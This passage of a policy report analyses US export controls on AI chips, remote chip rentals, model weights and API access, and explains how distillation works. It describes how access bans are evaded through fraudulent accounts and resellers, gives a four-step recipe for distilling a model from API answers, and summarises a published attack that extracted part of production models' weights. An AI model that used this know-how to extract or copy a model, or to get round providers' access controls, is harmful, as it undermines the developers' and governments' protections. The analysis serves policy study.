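A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the key from the hardware.

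This method is harder to fool than an inspector, who can be shown dummy servers. But a slow network makes a chip look suspicious even when it is where its owner says it is, and a chip doesn't reply if its owner has taken it offline, so someone must still investigate the chips that the system flags. Customers may also dislike it. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking features in the H20. The location software that Nvidia announced that December is optional, but a legal requirement would remove that choice.

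Location checks don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A chip in a Malaysian data centre passes the check even if a company in Beijing rents all of its computing power.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 this kind of rental was legal, because renting out a chip doesn't move it across a border. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the policy to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. Rogelberg reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. Huang called remote access a feature of the earlier policy.

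According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese companies train their most advanced models on American chips abroad and use Chinese chips at home mostly for simpler inference. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. ByteDance arranged for a cloud company called Aolani to install about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani's hardware was worth about $100 million before the deal, so the project amounted to a new data-centre business for one Chinese customer.

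For a while Chinese companies could apparently buy chips for their foreign sites too. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, which left it unclear whether Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed a licence. Commerce closed this loophole with new guidance about a year later, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they had already received, and nobody has published how many there were.

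One estimate of the rental market comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, which adds up known and suspected arrangements. It estimates that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American chips runs through data centres in the United States, and that most of this share is ByteDance renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. If those chips made up the entire 13 percent, the worldwide total would be about 460,000, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. The true total would be somewhat higher, since ByteDance doesn't account for all of the American share. But the Center gives a range of 10,000 to 200,000 chips for ByteDance, so any total based on that figure is just as uncertain.

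*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts instead from all the AI chips that American companies have sold, about 20 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves 16 million, and subtracting the capacity that the leading American developers use leaves about 11 million. Most of that serves other customers, so it is only an upper limit on what Chinese customers could be renting. This limit is ten times the other estimate, so it is consistent with that estimate but doesn't confirm it.

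Pressure to act on cloud access grew during 2026. In May, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) argued that if Washington kept restricting China's access to frontier AI, it would eventually have to restrict cloud access in some way. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August BIS was mapping where Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips, after the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to these rentals.

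### The November 2026 rule

The resulting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Its text calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's terminology. It requires a licence when all of these conditions hold:

- A company exports advanced AI chips or servers, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
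- It knows that they are for a data centre that will give customers direct or indirect access to a "significant volume" of computing power, which means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, added up across the chips.
- Those customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent company's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. This group includes mainland China and Hong Kong.

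BIS reviews applications case by case. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking who owns a customer. Suppliers and data centres must check both direct and indirect ownership.

An operator could try to stay under the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers over several buildings, so the rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition suits training particularly well, because a training run split between buildings needs a fast network, which is likely to make them count as linked.

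Two further provisions cover hardware that has already left the United States. A data centre that bought chips for local customers needs a licence for the change of use if it later rents them to Chinese customers above the threshold. Foreign suppliers can't rely on the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

The rule sets a 90-day deadline for services that were already running. A data centre that provided more than the threshold to such customers before publication must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". The threat is limited to future chips because the rule still regulates the movement of hardware, not the rental service itself. Losing access to new chips would be ruinous for an operator that plans to keep buying from Nvidia, but would matter much less to one that has all the chips it wants and expects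 to earn its money back from them. Morrison Foerster says BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments are open to challenge.

The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. But recommenders run on the same kinds of chips as language models, and several companies that want them, especially ByteDance, also develop language models. An operator would have to monitor what its customer was computing to know whether the exemption still applied.

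The rule is "interim final", so it applies while BIS accepts public comments until 19 January 2027. BIS could still change the threshold or how it adds up linked sites, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both.

Companies reacted before anyone had tested the rule in practice. By early December, they had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold.

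### What the threshold leaves open

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or about 333 B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia are more than 100 times the threshold, and the rule plainly covers projects like that one.

A Chinese company could use 760 rented H100s, without any licence, to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, which was among the world's best models at the end of 2024. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.788 million H800-hours for the full training of V3, and an H800 has the same TPP as an H100. On 760 of these chips, the training would take about 3,670 hours, or five months. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and needed about two months.

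It would be a poor way to compete at the frontier. The five months don't include the experiments before a final run, and a developer that can try an idea only twice a year learns slowly. CSIS gives a figure of 25,000 GPUs for GPT-4. If those were A100s, they would total about 125 million TPP, and the same run at the threshold would take ten times as long. Newer frontier models have used much more compute than GPT-4.

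The threshold restricts other work less. It applies to one data centre or one linked group, so a company could rent 750 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and have 7,500 in all. It couldn't easily train one large model on them, but it could serve users, run separate experiments or generate training data, because these jobs can be split into parts that run independently. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training at home and running their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which would reverse the earlier pattern. The rule also barely restricts the training step of distillation, because fine-tuning an existing open-weight model on a stronger model's answers involves far less text than pre-training and fits well under the threshold.

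The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips never leave the country and there is no export to license. In its report, the House Select Committee on the CCP had recommended restrictions on the use of exported chips and separate restrictions on cloud providers located in the United States, but BIS adopted only the first. ByteDance's estimated 60,000 Blackwell chips in American clouds are about 180 times the threshold that would apply in Malaysia.

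This gap may matter less than its size suggests. Rogelberg cites an argument from the Carnegie Endowment that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. Some of the American rentals may also serve TikTok's US business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent. But renting in the United States becomes more attractive if the foreign routes close. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House committee supports, would let BIS control cloud access as it controls exports.

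### Who will enforce it

BIS has to apply a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote, according to its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before in their experience.

The agency is also small for the task. CNAS found in 2025 that the agency had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The House Select Committee on the CCP calls enforcement under-resourced and says that low legal caps on civil penalties give exporters little reason to examine their customers closely. Criminal cases are hard to prove, and most begin after the chips have gone. Rentals would be even harder to investigate because no server goes missing. Investigators would need contracts,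 ownership records and usage logs from foreign companies, some of them in countries that earn a lot from the business.

The US government's commitment to the controls is also uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two directions for American policy, treating the controls as negotiable with Beijing or enforcing them firmly, and predicts something in between. Because BIS reviews applications case by case, it could refuse nearly all of those from data centres with Chinese customers, or approve most of them, without changing the rule.

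### Chips made in China

The remaining source is Chinese-made chips, which American licences can't directly restrict. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as roughly comparable to the H100, and reports an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. That is equivalent to at most about 200,000 H100s, less than half the number of Blackwells in the rental estimate (460,000), and each Blackwell is faster than an H100.

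Much of this output relied on foreign-made parts. TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for a Chinese design company, Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. Each Huawei 910C contains two dies, so the stock was enough for up to 1.5 million chips. The committee cites an October 2025 analysis in which the Institute for Progress reported that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found stockpiled foreign components.

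Chinese factories struggle to replace them. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, they have to print the finest patterns with older deep ultraviolet ones, often in several passes over the same layer. Each pass takes time and adds a chance of error. The Institute for Progress estimated the yield, the share of chips that work, at 5 to 20 percent for Huawei's Ascends and 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwells. After adjusting for quality and yield, it estimated that the United States and its partners could make 170 to 180 times as much advanced processor silicon as China.

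Memory is an even tighter limit. The same analysis estimated that the United States and its partners would make about 3,090 times as much high-bandwidth memory as China in 2025 and 70 times as much in 2026. The ratio falls mostly because China starts from almost nothing. China's 2026 output would be enough for about 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, which the Institute counts as equal to 55,000 of Nvidia's B300s, a top Blackwell model. Huawei may therefore be unable to finish its chips once its imported memory runs out, even if it has plenty of processor silicon from TSMC.

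Controls on chipmaking tools, memory and foundries target this route, but each has gaps. China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment and services in 2024, and its share of ASML's deep ultraviolet sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. Chinese factories have also kept making advanced chips by upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and help from outside engineers. The House committee objects to the foundry controls' exception for chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors, because a designer can stay just below the limit and still get a useful AI chip made abroad.

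## Can access to a model be export-controlled?

A chip has to be shipped to its buyer, but people can use a model without having a copy of it. A government can therefore control a model's weights, access to it through an API, or the answers it returns. Distilling a model by querying it requires access and answers, but not the weights. American law has covered weights more than access or answers. It included a control on weights from January 2025 to November 2026, restricted access to two models for eighteen days in June 2026, and has no general control on answers.

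### Weights

The control on weights came in the last week of the Biden administration, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. This was the worldwide licensing scheme for chips that President Trump later dropped. It also added an entry to the Commerce Department's control list, ECCN 4E091. (An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, is the label of an entry on that list; 3A090, the entry for AI chips, is another.)

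Entry 4E091 covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so reaching the threshold would take some 70 million chip-hours, or about four months on 25,000 H100s. Training DeepSeek's V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The estimate uses a common rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, with V3's 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

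BIS chose training compute as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The count included fine-tuning and other later training but left out "the collection and curation of the input training data". For a distilled model, the operations used to train the student would count, but apparently not those the teacher used to generate the answers the student was trained on. A distilled model could therefore be more capable than its official count would lead one to expect.

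A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would presume denial for most destinations and approval for 18 allies, and it exempted many transfers to companies based in those countries if they met security conditions. BIS said it was this strict because anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers, so a single leak might be permanent, and because someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the model's safeguards. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips under US export controls.

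Open-weight models were exempt. BIS judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none that had reached 10^26 operations. A company could add at least 2 × 10^25 operations of its own training to an open model without making the result subject to export controls. That is about six times what V3's training used, and far more than anyone would need to fine-tune an open model on a stronger model's answers.

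BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that there would be little reason to steal them. The control would therefore have loosened each time anyone released the weights of a more powerful model. A Chinese developer that released such a model, distilled or not, would have freed American models of the same level from the licence requirement.

4E091 would not have affected querying either. BIS left API access open so that people around the world could use the best models while the weights stayed in secure places. BIS also let American and allied companies share weights with their own foreign employees.

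No company ever had to comply with the rule, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it had told its staff not to enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later and that Commerce had only begun to rescind it, although some legal commentary treats the rule as dead from the May 2025 announcement. BIS finally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips, as Morrison Foerster reports. Since then no entry on the list has specifically covered model weights, though the general bans on exports to certain recipients and for certain military uses can still apply. American developers guard their best weights mainly because the weights are so valuable.

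### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) reports that no earlier export control had targeted specific AI models.

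Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

A reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards prompted the letter. The administration considered the weakness grave, while Anthropic considered it minor. Distillation was not a confirmed reason for the letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials also worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos and distilling it. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

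The government first eased the restriction on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give access to a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that Lutnick's letter expressly mentioned deemed exports, the legal category for releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States. So the government was still treating use of the model as an export while it relaxed the restriction.

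On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to his letter, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on releases of these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to some future models and a share of its computing power. Commerce obtained these commitments through a letter to one company, without issuing a public rule.

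The government has kept the option of sending another such letter. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that such a letter did not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications normally get, according to S&P Global (2026). He said developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models before release. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Officials can also get a similar result without a letter. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first offered it only to a small group of vetted partners.

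### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. The government had also used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's H20. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually concern specific buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

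The fullest legal analysis is Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which draws on the text of the letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce relied on two provisions. The first, a section of the EAR, covers exports for military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It fits the order badly, because the order also covered a Canadian or a Dane with no link to any army, and Commerce did not say which military-intelligence use it had in mind. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better, but Commerce must still show that letting someone use a model is an export.

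Commerce claimed two kinds of export. An ordinary export sends something out of the country. A deemed export occurs when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the company has exported the designs to India under this rule. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

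For users inside the United States, the question is whether a company "releases" a model by answering their queries. According to Harvard Law Review, saying that it does is a considerable stretch. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access to it or a brief look at an item is not necessarily enough. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees text on a screen and learns nothing directly about its weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

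Distillation is probably the government's best reply. If a foreign developer can recover much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, access may in practice transfer what the deemed-export rule is meant to protect. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies extract capabilities from Claude this way, which makes it awkward for the company to argue that access transfers nothing.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which they mostly can't. The EAR treats releasing source code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export but excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source from it. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should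 make a model's answers one.

The government's position is harder to defend than the comparison with decompiling suggests. An engineer who decompiles object code gets a version of the program itself, whereas distillation leaves the teacher's weights secret and produces new weights that behave like them on the kinds of question the developer asked. If imitating a product by using it were enough to make it "released," much online software would qualify, since competitors can study any product they can log in to. The government could answer that a model's outputs are unusually useful for building a rival product, because a developer can train on them directly. That is a good reason to want a rule on distillation, but it doesn't show that the present rule covers it.

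For users abroad, the government doesn't need the deemed-export theory, because the model's answer crosses the border, although the model itself does not. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would change this. The vote suggests that members thought existing law did not cover such use. This is decent but not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a point they believe an agency could already defend.

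Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government than Harvard Law Review, and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. On his reading, Commerce could justify the order as a precaution, because some of the model's answers might be controlled information. If the safeguards could not reliably block those answers, the only sure way to keep them from foreigners was to cut off access altogether. The order's legality would then depend partly on how well the safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review objects that if nobody has yet asked for those answers, there is again only potential access to them.

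Anthropic might also have invoked the EAR's exception for published software. This would have been a weak defence for the weights, because the company had made the service widely available without publishing the software.

Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute either. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so sanctions law can be applied to services more readily than the EAR can. But the emergency-powers statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

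Legion LegalTech, an American company that was building Fable 5 into its legal software, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had lost access to the model partly because it employs developers in Canada. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports the company's argument that no export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company also accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which left no order for the court to strike down, so the next company to receive such a letter will face much the same uncertainty.

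### Answers

A model's answers are information in the form of text, code or images, and most information is not subject to export control. The EAR covers "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item that the regulations cover. A model that wrote out unpublished process settings for a restricted chipmaking machine might be producing controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks some answers that would help with cyberattacks could also be controlled technology. An essay, a worked geometry problem or a function that sorts a list is not. The EAR also excludes most published information, and much of what a model writes restates public knowledge.

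A developer collecting answers for distillation mostly wants this ordinary material: solutions to mathematics problems, working programs, examples of how to use a search tool, and where possible the reasoning that led to each answer. None of it is sensitive by itself. The collection is valuable because it contains a great many good examples, but an export classification depends on what each piece of information is about. Gathering sixteen million uncontrolled answers, about as many as Anthropic reported, therefore doesn't make them controlled.

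If BIS wrote a rule about answers in bulk, or answers intended for training, it would in practice be regulating access to the model. A schoolchild and a rival developer may receive the same solution to the same problem, word for word. Only the customer's identity and pattern of queries distinguish the two cases, and the provider is the one that sees them.

### The companies' own bans

No general licence rule covers access, so American companies decide for themselves whether to serve Chinese users, and the leading ones have mostly decided not to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of places where developers may use their APIs, and none of the lists includes mainland China. Many Chinese developers used simple workarounds to reach OpenAI's models until July 2024, when the company began blocking API traffic from unsupported places. China's government also blocks ChatGPT, and it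 requires companies to register chatbots they offer to the Chinese public.

A Chinese company can easily get round a ban based on location by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, where access is supported, and signing up from there. In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms of service to exclude any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. BIS has applied a similar ownership test to chip buyers since 2023.

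A company with 45 percent Chinese ownership may pass the ownership test. Anthropic's terms also refer more broadly to control from an unsupported region, but a provider can't easily tell from a sign-up form who controls a private company. A developer's ban also depends on whether the cloud companies that resell its models apply it. When OpenAI cut off Chinese developers in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, from data centres outside the country.

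Providers enforce these bans by checking information such as internet addresses, phone numbers, payment cards and, for larger customers, company records. A determined user can fake or borrow most of these, or buy access from a "transfer station", a reseller that hides who sent each query. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which shows that someone has evaded the bans on a large scale.

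Even so, the bans are probably the main barrier between Chinese developers and American models. They make access slower, less reliable and more expensive, and they keep out companies that need an ordinary contract. But they are private policies, which a provider could change at any time if it wanted Chinese customers. A user who breaks them normally risks a closed account or a civil lawsuit, though Congress has considered bills that would take stronger action against distillation.

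### What a licence rule could stop

A permanent licence rule on access would turn these voluntary bans into law. It would apply to cloud resellers and every American provider, including smaller ones tempted by the customers that OpenAI and Anthropic turn away. Chinese companies with a reputation to protect, foreign investors or a need for American suppliers would have more to lose by breaking the rule.

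Export controls on access would do much less against a developer that already hides its identity. Someone who opens accounts under false names to evade a company's rules can use the same accounts to evade the government's. A nationality test like the one in June wouldn't, on its face, apply to an American citizen who buys answers and passes them on, unless the provider knew who the real customer was. Enforcement would also usually come too late, because BIS can't recall answers that a developer has already copied into a training set.

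How much a rule burdens ordinary users depends mostly on whom it bars from using the model. The June order excluded all foreign nationals, so a provider that wanted to keep serving Americans would have had to verify every user's citizenship or residency. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to consider whether they needed such checks. A consumer service would have to collect passports or residence papers even for everyday uses such as help with an email.

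Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so even a low error rate would affect many users. If a check wrongly rejected 1 percent of 200 million legitimate users, it would lock out 2 million people. Even if it also caught every one of 24,000 fraudulent accounts, it would reject more than 80 legitimate users for each fraudulent account it caught.

The lost users include people Washington would like to help. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies European policy, argued that the shut-off hurt defenders who were using the models to protect computer systems, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own.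 He cites night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption as earlier cases. He doesn't think loose controls work either, because large-scale exports end up in China by one route or another.

How often the government would impose such burdens depends on what it counts as dangerous. Hoefer distinguishes a broad standard, which covers any model with a sensitive capability, from a narrower one, which covers only models that add to the capabilities already available elsewhere. Nearly every frontier model could qualify under the broad standard. The narrower one would spare most models, but officials would have to know what the rest of the world's models can do, and they might act too late. The narrower standard makes more sense for distillation, because a developer gains little by copying a model no better than one it can download. But it would still cover the newest and best models,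 which customers most want to use.

A rule limited to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parents would burden ordinary users far less, because the leading providers already turn those customers away. For the same reason, it would add little protection against distillation. It would mainly extend the ban to providers that don't have one and add legal penalties for breaking it. Checks strict enough to catch false accounts would do more, but honest customers would have to go through them too.

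## How does querying one model improve another?

A developer that distills its own model can see the probability that the teacher, the model that supplies the answers, gives to every possible next word, while an outsider who queries the teacher through an API usually sees only the words in the answer. In laboratory experiments, this restriction has mattered less than one might expect for mathematics and programming, but the earlier training of the student, the model that learns from the answers, has mattered a great deal.

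### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its standard form. They worked with classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

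q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for class i, q_i is the probability of that class, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising T brings the probabilities closer together. To put numbers on an example from the paper, suppose a teacher is given a photograph of a BMW and produces logits of 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7, 0.25 and 0.005 percent. At a temperature of 5, they are about 70, 21 and 9 percent.

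The photograph's ordinary label contains only the word "car". The teacher's probabilities add that a car looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, and thousands of such comparisons show the student how the teacher generalises. At a temperature of 1 the small probabilities are too close to zero to affect training much, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature. In symbols, training minimises this loss:

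L = (1 − λ) × H(y, q at temperature 1) + λ × T² × H(p at temperature T, q at temperature T)

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the student's probabilities fit a target. It is the negative sum, over all classes, of the target probability times the logarithm of the student's probability. In the first term, the target y is the correct label, which trains the student to give the right answer. In the second, the target p is the teacher's full set of probabilities, with both models at the same high temperature. The weight λ sets the balance between the terms, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results when the correct labels had much less weight than the teacher's probabilities.

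The factor T² keeps the second term from losing influence as the temperature rises. Without it, the term's effect on the student's weights would shrink in proportion to 1/T², to a twenty-fifth of its normal strength at a temperature of 5. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The small network made 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every picture of a 3 from the small network's training data. After they adjusted one number that set how readily it guessed 3, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

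A language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and the model assigns each one a probability at every position in the text. A company that owns both models can therefore use these probabilities as a detailed target for the student at each position.

### Training on answers alone

A customer of an API gets less than this, but can still distill a model in four steps:

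1. Choose prompts that exercise the skills the student should learn.
2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers, often several for each prompt.
3. Filter the answers. A program can compare a mathematical result with a known solution or run a piece of code against tests, and another model can judge the rest.
4. Fine-tune the student, which means continuing its training from its existing weights, so that it becomes more likely to write the answers that remain.

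*HEAL* (2026) gives the loss for the last step. For a question q, a reasoning trace p and an answer a, it is:

L = − Σ_t log π(p_t | q, p_<t) − Σ_k log π(a_k | q, p, a_<k)

Here π is the probability that the student assigns to a token, given everything before it. The first sum runs over the tokens of the trace and the second over those of the answer. The loss falls as the student assigns higher probability to the teacher's text. This is the same next-token training that produced the student, except that a stronger model generated the text.

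Training on a teacher's answers works without access to its probabilities because the answers are samples from them. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) takes this argument from a 2016 paper by Kim and Rush. Suppose a teacher starts 70 percent of its solutions to a problem with algebra and 30 percent with a diagram. A thousand solutions will contain roughly 700 of one and 300 of the other, and a student trained on them can learn the proportions. A single solution shows only one of the two. A customer can make up for the missing probabilities by buying more answers, though never completely, because a long answer has far more possible continuations than anyone could sample. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that many steps in an argument have several valid next steps, but training on one sampled trace treats the teacher's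 choice as the only correct one.

### What reasoning traces add

A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives the student model almost nothing to learn from. A trace may run to thousands of tokens, each following from the earlier ones by a small step that the student can imitate. The student also learns to write out its own working, which lets it do more calculation on hard problems, since a model does a roughly fixed amount per token.

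*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the difference using three commercial models as teachers and Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta with 3 billion weights, as the student. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student solved under 1 percent before training and 3.4 percent after training on questions and answers alone. Training on traces from Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini raised its score to between 52 and 55 percent. The gain from traces was small on the harder MATH problems, where the student solved 11.3 percent after training on questions and answers alone and 12.1 to 16.3 percent after training on traces.

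The arithmetic result exaggerates what the student learned from the teachers. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model scores above 70 percent on GSM8K, so the base model could be tuned to do well without these teachers, and the traces mostly taught it to work through a problem before answering. The MATH result is therefore the better guide to how much new skill a small student gains.

The experiment also compared full traces with the summaries that some companies show instead. The student model improved when trained on summaries, but less than with full traces, and it generally improved least with bare answers. This would help explain why DeepSeek, as Anthropic reported, asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers.

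### Using the teacher as a grader

A teacher model can also help by judging answers instead of writing them for the student to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the reasoning model of that name, describes how the team had its earlier model, V3, compare pairs of answers to the same question. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They used these verdicts to train a reward model, which then scored new answers during reinforcement learning. V3 is DeepSeek's own model, but a developer could get such verdicts from any capable model through an API.

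A teacher model's grade on an answer contains much less information than a worked solution. But because the grade applies to the student model's own attempt, it can help correct mistakes that the teacher would never make and that would never come up in the teacher's solutions.

Graders also help choose the training data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade two existing models' answers to tens of thousands of questions, then discarded every question that either model answered correctly.

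### Recovering weights is a different problem

Unlike distillation, parameter extraction tries to work out a model's weights from its answers, and it has recovered very little. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reported the first attack to extract precise weights from commercial language models. For under $20 in queries, they recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation they could not determine, along with the models' internal width (1,024 numbers for ada and 2,048 for babbage). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost less than $2,000.

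The final layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which Carlini and colleagues tested their method, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million out of 65 billion (0.4 percent). After they told the companies, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

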